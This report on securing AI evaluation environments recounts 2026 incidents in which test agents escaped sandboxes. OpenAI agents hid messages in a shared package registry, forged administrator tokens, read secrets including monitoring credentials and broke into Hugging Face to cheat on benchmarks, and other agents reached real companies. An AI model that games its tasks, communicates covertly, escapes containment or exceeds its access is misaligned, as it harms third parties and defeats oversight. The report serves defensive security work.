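# Securing and governing the environments in which frontier AI models are tested

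## What an evaluation environment is and why it has to be secured

Before an AI developer releases a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time, it tests what the model can do. Outside companies and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also run their own tests. To measure a dangerous skill such as breaking into computers, testers connect the model to tools like a command line or a browser and let it work towards a goal over many steps. A model with these tools is called an agent. The evaluation environment is the machines, networks, tools and supporting services around the agent.

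In 2026, AI agents went from several test environments into production systems, which are systems in live use by an organisation or its customers. Agents at OpenAI got out through a software store shared by many test runs, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic's models reached three organisations because a test company's environment had an internet connection left open by mistake. AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, and its agents acted against real people. A test network full of made-up companies can look harmless because nothing inside it is real, as Anthropic conceded in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

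### One run from start to finish

A tester who wants to know whether a model can break into a poorly protected server usually gives the model a capture-the-flag task, a security exercise in which the participant must break into a designated machine and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. The steps of such a test are easiest to follow in Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for running evaluations.

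Inspect first starts the sandboxes. A sandbox is a confined space in which code or an agent runs, meant to keep it from everything outside. Many sandboxes are containers, which share the kernel (the core of the operating system) with the machine they run on. An agent that takes over that kernel controls everything else on the machine. A micro VM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, adds another barrier. For a capture-the-flag task, the tester can define one sandbox for the agent and another named "victim", as in an example in *Sandboxing*, AISI's guide to sandboxes in Inspect. Inspect then copies the flag into the victim, runs any set-up script, and gives the model its instructions and a list of tools.

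The model runs elsewhere, typically on its developer's servers. It responds with text, which can include requests to use a tool, such as a command that lists a directory or scans a network address. Inspect also runs outside the sandbox. It passes the command in, collects the output and returns it to the model, which chooses its next step. In *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, AISI gave security as one reason for this design, since Inspect starts everything that happens inside the sandbox. It added that a sandboxed agent might in future try to attack Inspect's own code. The exchange continues until the agent submits an answer or uses up its allowance. A scorer, usually a short program, compares the answer with the flag, and Inspect deletes the containers and their networks.

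A single run is weak evidence of what a model can do, because a model may fail a task nine times and solve it on the tenth. ExploitGym, a benchmark that OpenAI uses to measure whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, has 898 tasks, so ten attempts at each by two models would take 17,960 runs. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs from its past cyber evaluations. A behaviour that occurs once in 50,000 runs would occur about three times at that volume, and no tester reads every transcript as it comes in.

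Inspect gives each attempt its own sandbox, so one agent cannot disturb another's files, but the sandboxes may still share other infrastructure. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, runs such tests on a system whose sandboxes share the machines of a cluster, according to its guide *Isolation Levels*. At OpenAI, many runs fetched software from the same internal store. If an agent leaves a file in a shared service, deleting its sandbox does not remove the file, and the next agent may find it.

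### Why testers switch safeguards off

Developers release models with safeguards: classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests or answers, system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's own), and monitoring for misuse. If a model fails a hacking test with these in place, it may have lacked the skill, or a classifier may have stopped it. OpenAI therefore runs ExploitGym without its production classifiers, to estimate the most that a model can do and to design safeguards to match. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI has developers' permission to disable their cyber classifiers for the same purpose. This approach is sound because safeguards sometimes fail, and a developer needs to know what a model can do without them before deciding how strong they must be.

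Testers vary in how many safeguards they remove. The Claude models in Anthropic's incidents ran without the released product's classifiers and monitoring but kept their safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful work. Some evaluations use a "helpful-only" version, which also lacks safety training.

The difference in behaviour can be large. After its incident, OpenAI ran preliminary experiments to measure how often a model attacked infrastructure outside its task during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the commercial product's system prompt and surrounding software, although this was a favourable result rather than an average. Even a tenfold drop would mean the model was more dangerous to run in the test than in the product. Anthropic concluded that testing without safeguards is safe only if the environment contains the model.

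Testers can still monitor the model during an evaluation. A classifier that blocks an action changes the score, but a monitor that only raises an alarm does not affect the measurement unless someone decides to stop the run. One such method is chain-of-thought monitoring, the automated review of a model's written reasoning and tool actions for signs of trouble. However, OpenAI had concentrated that monitoring on its staff's use of coding agents, not on research runs, and AISI had no monitoring built to follow the evaluation live.

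### What a test has to let in

An empty machine with no connections would be the safest environment, but it would measure very little. Software work depends on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers download, and an agent without them may fail for reasons unrelated to its skill. OpenAI allowed package installation in some runs and limited browsing in others, and it intended still others to have neither.

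Targets also have to resemble real ones, or the score will not carry over to real networks. Anthropic pointed out that because test networks commonly contain realistic details, a model cannot reliably tell from a target's realistic appearance that it has left the exercise. AISI gave agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker.

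Each of these allowances makes an opening in the wall around the test. The terms below come from ordinary network security.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Trust boundary | A line across which someone must check requests, data or code because the two sides are not equally trusted | A shop's web server works out the price of a basket again instead of accepting the total sent by the buyer's browser |
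| Least privilege | The rule that each user, program or agent gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it | A nightly backup job can read the customer database but cannot delete from it |
| Credential | A password, token or key that proves identity and carries access rights | The key file with which an administrator logs in to a server |
| Egress | Network traffic leaving an environment | An office laptop sends a request to a news site |
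| Package registry | A store from which machines download software packages | A programmer types one command and her computer fetches a charting library from PyPI, the public store for Python software |
| Caching proxy | A server that fetches files and keeps copies for machines that may not reach the public store | An office server downloads a system update once and passes it to 200 laptops |
| Shared component | A service that many test runs use, or that tests and other systems both use | One log-in service admits staff to both email and payroll |
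| Transitive access | Reaching a forbidden system through a permitted one that can itself reach it | A visitor's laptop cannot open the file server but can control a printer that saves its scans there |
| Lateral movement | Going from one compromised system to others connected to it | An intruder on a receptionist's computer finds an administrator's saved password and logs in to the payroll server |
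| Zero-day | A software vulnerability unknown to the maker when someone first uses it | Attackers use a flaw in a phone's photo viewer before the manufacturer has heard of it |

Testers install a caching proxy so that sandboxes can get packages without outbound network access of their own, but the proxy itself needs that access to fetch them. It therefore sits on the trust boundary, and every run behind it depends on its security. If an agent can make the proxy fetch arbitrary addresses, every sandbox can reach the internet through it, even though none has a direct connection. Under least privilege, each run would get a short-lived credential that can only read packages, but OpenAI had given many runs the same credential.

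### How close a test stands to live systems

A test environment is near a live system when there is a route from one to the other, however far apart the machines are. The two may share a network, an identity service that checks who is logging in, or a secret store that keeps passwords and keys for programs to use. One credential for the secret store gives access to many more. If the two share a cloud account, an agent with administrator rights could create machines or open connections next to those that serve customers. An outside vendor may also run tests for several developers on the same equipment.

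Anthropic ran its evaluations on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data, and AISI used virtual machines to keep its agents away from the rest of its infrastructure. Neither reported a breach of the systems it had isolated, but these measures did not protect third parties on the internet from the agents.

Testers can keep an agent away from live systems in three ways, which differ greatly in strength.

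Physical separation, or an air gap, means that no cable or radio link joins the test machines to any other network. Inspect can run on such a machine if the operator loads the container images, helper programs and anything else the agent may need beforehand. The model also has to be inside the air gap, which is awkward for outside testers because they commonly reach an unreleased model over a connection to its developer. Rules that block every route out can also make an environment offline without physical separation. OpenAI described offline environments for training and testing its frontier models in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026.

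When network rules separate the machines, they still have a connection, and software decides what may pass. At the strict level of METR's system, a sandbox starts with no internet access. The tester can then allow individual hosts, such as the two that serve Python packages, which the agent can reach only by their exact names and only for web traffic. Such rules are practical but easy to get wrong. Inspect normally writes a configuration that turns the network off, but a tester who supplies a custom one, perhaps only to give a container more memory, replaces the whole configuration. Docker, the software that runs the containers, allows outbound internet access by default, so the container can reach the internet if the custom configuration leaves out the line that turns the network off.

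A sandbox's rules also cover only what runs inside it. Some model providers offer web search or code execution on their own servers, where these rules don't apply, and METR advises testers to treat enabling such a tool as granting network access. An agent that breaks out of its container may also reach a host machine with wider permissions. AISI therefore grades isolation on three scales: which tools the model has, how well the host machine is protected, and what network traffic is allowed.

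Separation by instruction means telling the model in the prompt that it has no internet access, or that certain systems are out of bounds, without enforcing it. Instructions do have some effect. Anthropic thought its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope. But an instruction works only if the model follows it, and the test is meant to find out how the model behaves. A false instruction can also cause harm. Anthropic told its models in the prompt that there was no internet access, so they took the real companies they came upon for part of the simulation.

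### Who else a failure can reach

A developer's customers are at risk when test machines share an identity service, a secret store or a network with the product. OpenAI reported that the July incident did not affect customer data or how its products worked. Other companies' customers are also at risk, because an agent that breaks into a hosting platform may find data belonging to the platform's users. Inaccurate test scores can also harm customers. An agent that finds the solution to a task online gets credit for a skill it has not demonstrated, and the developer may then choose the released model's safeguards based on that score.

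Developers and their partners or suppliers can expose each other to harm. A vendor that misconfigures a test environment exposes every developer that relies on it, and Anthropic concluded that vendors' infrastructure needs the same monitoring and hardening as its own. In the other direction, OpenAI's agents found unknown flaws in the package registry software of JFrog, an outside company, which then had to work with OpenAI on fixes. Hugging Face was also an OpenAI supplier. Outside evaluators add another risk because they need access to models that the developer is still guarding. RUSI (2026), a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 experts on that problem and produced a matrix of access types and their risks.

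Regulators may learn of a failure late or not at all. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reported that American state laws impose few requirements on models in internal use. California's law, the only one of three then in force, requires large developers to report regularly on such risks to a state office but sets no minimum standard for the reports. Transformer judged that OpenAI might not have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under that law. Governments also lose evidence when testing stops. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its own incident and could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, as it reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

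## OpenAI's shared package registry, April to July 2026

Agents at OpenAI installed software from a shared package registry, which ran on JFrog's Artifactory software and was hosted by OpenAI itself. Between April and July 2026, the agents used the registry to exchange messages, then to reach the internet, and finally to get into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. A different control failed at each stage. OpenAI rebuilt the registry in early July, but agents were back on the internet within two days.

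### How OpenAI meant the environment to work

OpenAI trained and tested models in what it called a container-as-a-service environment. Each run got its own container with ordinary computer tools, such as a command line, Python, a browser and a package installer. The container was meant to separate the run from other runs and from the host machine. OpenAI set the network rules separately, and they varied with the work.

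The containers in these evaluations had no direct internet access. OpenAI said its network controls were meant to guard against uncontrolled outbound traffic, contact with prohibited destinations, and too little information about what a model had done on the network.

Packages came from the internally hosted registry, which acted as a caching proxy. OpenAI intended this to reduce outside contact and make installation more reliable. Some workloads could also reach internet content through a separate web cache, under rules that OpenAI enforced centrally.

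Many workloads logged in to the registry with the same credential. OpenAI provided it so that agents could install packages, and has described no security purpose for sharing it. A single login is easy to distribute to thousands of containers, but it makes it harder to tell which model did what, because every run logs in as the same user.

Artifactory sat on the trust boundary, where it supplied software and also had to keep traces of one run from reaching the next. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), it is not explicitly designed to keep users' activity separate or to prevent users from communicating.

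### May: stored files become a message board

The first known case of an agent writing its own file to the registry was on 20 April. The message board grew out of two training tasks in May, neither related to hacking.

On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so OpenAI had accidentally set it an impossible task. The agent tried and failed to make the registry connect to the outside, and left a file there while trying. On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database file that it also could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, so it stored a note in the registry: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" On 13 May, other agents exploring the registry found notes like this one and began to write their own.

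The shared credential let agents store files that other runs could read, so no agent had to break into another's container or exploit a vulnerability. OpenAI had separated the runs' containers but not the storage behind them.

JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) describes the credential as an upload credential that had been "left behind" and that served the agents as shared memory, whereas OpenAI called it a reader credential. Both descriptions may be accurate. A caching registry stores something new whenever a user requests a package it does not yet hold, so a read request can leave a trace that others can find. Removing upload rights would probably not have stopped the agents from communicating, because METR found that agents on July's main message board needed only the permissions for installing packages, and that agents could see one another's installations before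 any of them had posted a message.

By 17 June, agents were also exchanging messages on a second Artifactory instance.

### 26 May: the registry fetches outside pages

On 26 May, agents got the registry to fetch pages from the internet and return them. The same attempt had failed on 8 May. Security engineers call this type of flaw server-side request forgery. It lets a user who cannot reach an address send the request through a server that can.

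The registry made the connections, so OpenAI's rule against direct connections held. OpenAI recorded that agents could use the registry as a relay to arbitrary hosts, so no rule outside the registry can have limited it to the public package stores. The check on whether a fetch was legitimate was in Artifactory's own code, which had a flaw.

Agents relied partly on information that others had posted on the message board, and on 26 June they began explicitly sharing the technique. Letting strangers read files had looked harmless in early May, but this weakness made the next one easier to find.

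On 12 June, agents also got the registry to query one of its own internal interfaces, which was closed to outside callers. The interface returned only a version number, but the agents had found a way to send requests from the registry's own machine. A common weakness in services is that they restrict such requests less than those from outside.

OpenAI had set up the web cache so that workloads could reach internet content, but the cache's controls also let through requests that changed things on outside sites. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload used it to create content on Hugging Face, including a small relay for further traffic. OpenAI found no evidence that this activity was connected to the break-in that Hugging Face disclosed in July.

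An OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access around 26 May, but the activity continued into June. During those weeks OpenAI was training the internal research model that later drove most of the July incident. The model therefore had access during training to a message board and a route to the internet that OpenAI had not intended to provide.

### 26 June: from a shared login to administrator rights

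The next failure came during an evaluation with ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark. Artifactory gives each user a token, which is signed data that records the user's identity and permissions. The registry has to check the signature when it renews a token, since otherwise anyone could write a token that grants more rights. Artifactory's renewal service did not check it properly, and agents that started with only the shared credential obtained a validly signed administrator token.

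Within 22 minutes the agents had used it to create two administrator accounts of their own. They then installed plugins, which are scripts that extend what Artifactory can do. By 29 June these plugins allowed them to run commands inside the registry. Administrator accounts and plugins stay in place when a test run ends, so each new agent could start where an earlier one had stopped.

Sharing one login among many workloads was only partly to blame. According to JFrog's security advisories, the flaw let non-administrators obtain an administrator token, and a separate login for each run would still have been a non-administrator's login. Separate logins would have made it easier for OpenAI to identify the responsible run from the registry's records and cut it off without stopping package installation for everyone else.

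A monitoring alert on 27 June led staff to the ExploitGym run, which they allowed to continue. The agents' traffic grew until the registry stopped working late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised user account, unauthorised repositories and the plugins. They concluded that someone had gained administrator control of the registry. The responders took it offline, kept its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials.

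### Why the rebuilt registry failed as well

A rebuilt registry came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. OpenAI had removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable paths in Artifactory and limited the kinds of requests agents could make. It also reported the administrator flaw to JFrog that day. Around midday, the registry blocked three attempts to reach outside addresses. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, an agent opened a public bug-tracking page through the registry, using a flaw that neither company had known about.

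OpenAI had fixed the faults it knew of but left the registry where it was, so agents could still send requests to a large program with internet access, and the same sort of mistake can occur in many places in such a program. JFrog later published six entries for flaws that made Artifactory send requests to unintended addresses. One was in the general address check, and the others were in the parts that handle Terraform, Ansible, Cargo, CocoaPods and downloads from version-control systems. Artifactory supports many package formats, each with its own rules about where to fetch files, so blocking a faulty path for one format does not protect the others. OpenAI has not identified which of the six flaws, if any, its agents used.

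Removing the shared credential was less effective than it seemed, because the agents did not need it. On 9 July the registry issued them anonymous tokens that were valid for a year. Ten days later, parts of its cache were still readable without logging in. According to ToolsLib (2026), JFrog's release notes warned that several of the flaws could together lead to a critical attack if anonymous access is on. The setting is off by default, and JFrog does not recommend it for production use. OpenAI has not said how it configured the registry. Another flaw, which JFrog published in August, could cause the registry to issue an anonymous token even with the setting off, so careful configuration might not have been enough either.

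The repair partly worked. Agents that held anonymous tokens tried to use them to obtain administrator rights and failed. The agents regained those rights only on 13 July, through a new flaw.

The message board also returned, in a form that the new limits did not cover. Instead of storing notes in files, agents created folders in the registry and wrote their messages in the folder names. The first such message dates from the afternoon of 8 July. The agents behind it ran on the research model that had trained while the earlier board existed. When OpenAI's responders rebuilt the registry, its incident leaders had not understood that agents had been using it to communicate.

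The clearest example of the weakness came on 9 July, when two agents independently broke out of their sandboxes and gained full control of the virtual machine around them. One then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The controls made no difference, because the agent got out through the registry, a permitted service with its own internet connection.

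Agents attacked the registry's other functions too. Artifactory also stored container images, the files from which new containers start. Beginning on 9 July, agents in one run exploited another zero-day to place their own image in the registry's cache under the name of a trusted one. They wanted only their assigned target to start from the false image, which would have let them complete their task. But any other container that requested the trusted name could have received the same image. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution had worked but found no evidence that any workload used the false image.

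On 13 July, agents exploited another zero-day, in how Artifactory processed Ruby packages. They ran code inside the registry and took the key it uses to sign administrator tokens. They could then make valid tokens themselves, so the repair to the renewal service no longer stopped them. During the same days, other agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, which they had reached using the registry.

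### 19 July: from the registry into OpenAI's infrastructure

For most of this period, the agents used the registry to get out of their test environments, but on 19 July they used it to get further into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI described two evaluation runs.

In one of them, agents noticed that the machine hosting an Artifactory container was running a Linux kernel with a recent, publicly known flaw. The container shared that kernel, and the agents adapted an existing exploit to gain root, the account with unlimited rights, on the host machine. This step required no zero-day. A kernel without the flaw would have stopped this exploit, and running the registry in a micro VM would have put a second kernel between the agents and the host.

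The second run used a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's next model, Astra. Its agents found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in the part of the cache anyone could read, along with what they needed to decrypt it and code for making tokens. OpenAI had not yet replaced the key, so agents again became administrators of the registry. OpenAI's account suggests that it discovered the theft only during the investigation that followed. The shared storage did its greatest damage here by passing the means of an intrusion from one model to another across separate tests.

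These agents then reached Kubernetes, the software OpenAI used to run containers across a cluster of machines. They became administrators of the cluster, which gave them control over what ran on its machines. They also obtained tokens for OpenAI's secret store in the cloud, its identity service, and the platform that built and tested software for the container environment.

Agents used cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from the secret store. These included the registry's master keys and credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which had raised an alert a few hours earlier. OpenAI has not described any use of the sensor credentials, but their exposure matters because an intruder who controls the monitoring can hide what they do afterwards.

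The agents also created load balancers, which accept traffic at a public address and pass it to internal machines. The danger until then had been agents reaching out, but the load balancers may have opened a limited part of the container environment to incoming internet traffic. OpenAI did not report whether anyone outside used them.

According to OpenAI's timeline, agents read the secrets at 14:43 UTC, over an hour before agents gained root on the registry's host at 15:59. The timeline also does not assign each event to a run, so it does not quite support a single path from the registry to its host, then to the cluster and the secrets. Several routes inwards were probably open at the same time. If so, closing the kernel flaw alone would not have protected the secrets.

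At 17:34 an agent captured the flag of a benchmark task, using a working exploit for the kind of memory flaw the task was about. OpenAI's responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs three minutes later. They then removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, disabled 311 registry repositories that agents had used for messages, and began a full rebuild of the cluster, its database and its storage. By 20 July OpenAI had cut research containers off from Artifactory, and it later removed the registry from that environment.

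OpenAI itself concluded that the incident affected neither customer data nor its products. METR investigated the agents' behaviour on site, but its investigation did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. It did not see OpenAI's report before publication or set out to confirm the report's claims. OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but did not list which ones. OpenAI's conclusion is plausible, since the events took place in a research environment. But OpenAI has not published what the 956 secrets gave access to, and without that information readers cannot judge how close the agents came to anything that customers depend on.

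### What drove the probing

After the incident, OpenAI reviewed its ExploitGym results and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. On average, an unsolved task came up more than forty times as often as a solved one.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible, although a task can be unsolved without being impossible. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* relays an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. That would be roughly 270 to 360 tasks, well above the 198 that nobody had solved. Both figures can be right if agents solved some of the "impossible" tasks another way, such as through a different vulnerability or by cheating. METR, which uses "impossible" to mean only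 that the intended vulnerability cannot be exploited, also found that the agents looking for a way to cheat through Artifactory usually had an impossible task.

OpenAI also let some agents do far more reasoning than its products allow. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the message board. An agent with an impossible task and a high reasoning limit has plenty of time left after it runs out of legitimate ideas.

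Neither explanation covers why the agents turned to the infrastructure rather than giving up, so OpenAI looked at how it had trained them. In one training task, an agent was told to publish a post showing a particular time on a mock social media site, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser ran with root privileges, used them to change the time, and received a reward. In such cases, training teaches a model to search its environment for another tool when one is missing. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more frequent over one of the training runs behind the research model.

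The habit of leaving messages seems to have a similar origin. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes they generalised from this and improvised their own channels when the tool was absent. Over the training run it examined, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as passing on data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

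Removing the impossible tasks would therefore help, but I doubt it would be enough. It would also be hard to do, because, as METR pointed out, it is not always easy to tell whether a vulnerability can be exploited, which is how the broken tasks got into the benchmark. The problem also occurs outside hacking tests. The May tasks involving the spreadsheet and the protein file were ordinary tasks with a missing input, and in training runs of this size OpenAI cannot ensure that every task can be solved in the way it intended.

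### JFrog's fixes

JFrog published 13 Artifactory flaws on 27 July, three weeks after OpenAI's first report. It added 25 on 12 August, 4 on 25 August and 1 on 28 August. This brought the total to 43 in about a month, compared with 9 in the previous two and a half years. For each flaw, JFrog listed the affected and fixed versions. It had already protected its cloud customers, but customers who host Artifactory themselves, as OpenAI did, had to upgrade.

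JFrog fixed nine of July's 13 flaws in version 7.161.15 and in updates to older versions, and fixed the other four in other releases. OpenAI has given the public catalogue number of only one Artifactory flaw that its agents exploited, the one in the image cache. The other matches in this table are based on the similarity between OpenAI's description and JFrog's.

| What failed at OpenAI | Entry in JFrog's notice | JFrog's rating | Published | Fixed in |
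|---|---|---|---|---|
| The registry fetched addresses that agents chose (from 26 May) | Possibly CVE-2026-65618, 65923, 65924 or 65925 | Medium | 27 July | 7.133.6 for the first; 7.161.15 and updates to older versions for the rest |
| The renewal service issued an administrator token (26 June) | CVE-2026-65616, by description | High | 27 July | 7.146.27 |
| The image cache stored a false image under a trusted name (from 9 July) | CVE-2026-66384, confirmed by OpenAI | Medium | 12 August | 7.161.16 and 7.146.35 |
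| Package processing let agents run code in the registry (13 July) | CVE-2026-65617, by description | High | 27 July | 7.161.15 and updates to older versions |

JFrog rated the four request flaws of July as medium severity, which is reasonable when a registry serves a company's own programmers. But OpenAI's registry helped isolate the test environment, and a flaw of the same kind opened a route to the internet. An operator that prioritized repairs by severity alone would have fixed eight other flaws from the same day first.

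Eight of the nine flaws fixed in 7.161.15 are credited to OpenAI researchers, according to noze. So is at least one flaw from August, according to a copy of the record in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-65926* (2026). A credit does not mean that agents exploited the flaw during a test. After the incident, OpenAI also had its own models search for vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, and some of the credited flaws may come from that search. it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach* noted that JFrog had not disclosed which version of Artifactory OpenAI was running, which makes it harder for other companies to judge whether they had the same exposure.

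JFrog concluded that the speed of repair is now the leading factor in security. It stated that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, without specifying which event it meant. Fast repair matters to JFrog's other customers, who would otherwise be open to attack by anyone who learned of the flaws. But slow repair is an unconvincing explanation for what went wrong at OpenAI. OpenAI rebuilt its registry within a day of finding the takeover, and agents then used new flaws on 8, 9 and 13 July. The agents were finding flaws that nobody had reported and that therefore had no patch. JFrog said the full chain of events took 3 million GPU hours, an amount of searching that few software makers could match in their own testing.

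The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has since added the image-cache flaw to its list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. AI Analytics' *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) dates the entry to 27 August and does not identify who exploited the flaw, so the listing may be based only on what OpenAI's agents did.

The flaw of 28 August was the only one of the 43 that JFrog rated critical. In a default configuration, anyone who could reach the registry over the network could use it to gain administrator rights without logging in. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) cited reports that attackers were exploiting it, and CISA listed it on 2 September. Neither agency connected it to OpenAI's tests. JFrog has moved its patches for self-hosted customers behind a login. The public notes in *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* now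 contain only highlights, and customers must sign in to see the list of fixed bugs.

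## Hugging Face and the other organisations reached from OpenAI's tests

In July 2026, while some agents were taking over OpenAI's package registry, others used it to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face. On 16 July, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI agents had carried out an intrusion from start to finish and that it did not know which model they ran on. OpenAI did not recognise the agents as its own until four days later.

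The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their ExploitGym tasks, and both companies believe the agents broke in to cheat. Hugging Face also held private files for CyberGym, a related benchmark.

### The scale of the intrusion

Hugging Face published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The accompanying interactive replay contains 17,613 actions taken between 9 and 13 July. The true number is probably higher, because the company recovered only some of the agents' logs, according to the summary that Schneier reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

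Not all of these actions were attacks on Hugging Face. The daily totals in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* include 3,779 actions on 9 July, when the agents left OpenAI's environment and set up a base elsewhere, and 1,135 on 10 July, when they mostly explored. OpenAI dates the first disclosure of files from a Hugging Face production machine to 11 July, so over a quarter of the recorded actions came before the break-in. That day, a Saturday, was the busiest, with 7,677 actions.

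By the time Hugging Face cut them off on Monday, the agents had run code on 41 of the production containers it uses to process datasets. They had also downloaded four private code repositories and taken credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code hosting and staff messaging.

### How they got in and spread

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face's site. It checked that the accounts could upload files and posted the credentials on the agents' message board, where agents in later tests could find them. The credentials did not give access to any production system. Anyone can register for an account that can upload files, so the credentials mainly saved the agents from having to register and put the activity under real users' names.

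An agent got into Hugging Face's production environment through the system that processes datasets. When a user uploads a dataset, automated workers open it to show sample rows and make it searchable. The files come from strangers and can include settings that tell the worker where to find the data. On 11 July, the agent uploaded a dataset that caused a worker to return files from its own disk, including credentials for the production environment. Hugging Face had a list of permitted addresses for data, but according to noze, it covered only remote addresses and not the worker's own files.

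Later that day, agents used a second flaw, in which a worker executed text from a dataset's settings as code. This let them run commands on the workers. Hugging Face has to open strangers' files to provide its service, but it could have run the workers with few credentials and little access to other systems, as a tester has to do with an agent.

The workers ran on larger machines called nodes, which were grouped into clusters. Programs on a worker could reach the cloud provider's metadata service, which supplies the node's credentials. Hugging Face blocked that access across the cluster after the incident. OpenAI confirmed that agents gained root on at least one node. According to noze's account of Hugging Face's timeline, they ran self-restarting processes on eleven. Both numbers are compatible with 41 workers, because one node runs many containers.

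The most damaging step came shortly before midnight, when an agent read the credential for a shared connector that Hugging Face used to manage access to its clusters. A provisioning error had placed the connector's account in a group with unrestricted rights. The agent used the credential to list about 54 destinations. OpenAI described this access as equivalent to an administrator's but read-only. Within hours, agents also created containers with wide permissions in two connected clusters. The agents had gone from running code on one worker to having administrator rights in several clusters in less than 13 hours.

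The agents also found a signing key among the cluster's secrets and used it to make valid identity tokens. They used a key for Hugging Face's private network to connect an outside machine to it, which let them reach 181 devices. Hugging Face had restricted access to its code repositories to that network, so the restriction no longer kept the agents out.

noze concluded that these identities mattered more than the software flaws. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reaches the same view and recommends least privilege and short-lived credentials. The sequence of events supports them. The dataset flaws exposed one service, while the connector, the signing key and the network key opened the systems around it. Correct permissions on the connector would have kept the agents in fewer clusters even if Hugging Face had never found the flaws.

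Some limits held. One agent obtained a node's temporary credentials and tried to list the wider cluster's contents and read its secrets, but the cluster denied it access. Hugging Face also blocked direct outbound traffic in places, but the agents got around this by sending traffic through a public Space, a small web application hosted on Hugging Face's site.

### What the agents read, changed and left alone

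| Part of Hugging Face | What the agents read or took | What they changed | What Hugging Face found untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' content | Five datasets linked to ExploitGym and CyberGym | They copied some private data into public datasets | All other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces and packages |
| Dataset service | Workers' files and credentials, an internal database, and metadata about search queries | They installed a control program on workers | The database's contents, which they read but did not alter |
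| Clusters and internal network | Production secrets and credentials | They created privileged containers and added an outside machine to the private network | No complete list published |
| Source code and software | Four private code repositories | They altered one private repository and opened a draft request to merge the change | Published packages and container images |

The accounts differ on how many datasets were involved. Hugging Face counted five. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), a review by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists three partial datasets, all from CyberGym. The alliance compiled the review with Hugging Face's input. It may have counted the datasets the agents took, while Hugging Face counted the ones they opened. OpenAI's August report also mentions rows from private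 datasets and a private 731 MB CyberGym file in a user's account, which may or may not belong to the same five.

The two companies' accounts also differ on source code. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches, according to noze, but OpenAI later reported that agents had modified a private repository and made its automated build system run a small program that contacted an outside address. Someone then closed the pull request without merging it and deleted the branch. Both accounts could be correct if Hugging Face's reviewers looked only at what remained afterwards. The change did not reach any software that users download.

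Hugging Face's claim about the five datasets rests on its own logs and those it recovered from the agents. The claim is fairly credible because OpenAI investigated from its own side and did not report any other affected customers. However, noze pointed out that no outside forensic firm had published a confirmation by the end of July.

Strangers may also have obtained some of what the agents took. The agents passed commands and stolen data through public datasets, text-sharing sites and services that record web requests, rather than through a server of their own. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an analysis by a threat-intelligence team, describes two of these datasets, which anyone could open during the attack. The team found 544 files there and retrieved 510, all uploaded in under nine hours. They included 55 internal configuration files, a cloud credential that was still valid when the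 agents posted it, and a database credential with no expiry date.

Hugging Face had also sent the files to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where paying subscribers could still obtain them. The team did not report any misuse of the data, and agents had encrypted some of the files they uploaded. Hugging Face still had to replace every exposed credential as well as cut off the agents, and it advised all its users to replace their access tokens.

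SC Media's team also found tools for listing everything in the cloud account and examining backup copies of disks, as well as signs of an unexplained change to a container image. The team argued that a search for test answers did not explain the tools. That is less clear to us, because an agent that does not know where the answers are has a reason to look everywhere. The apparent change to the image is harder to explain this way. The motive made little difference to Hugging Face, which had to investigate the same systems either way.

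### Detection and containment

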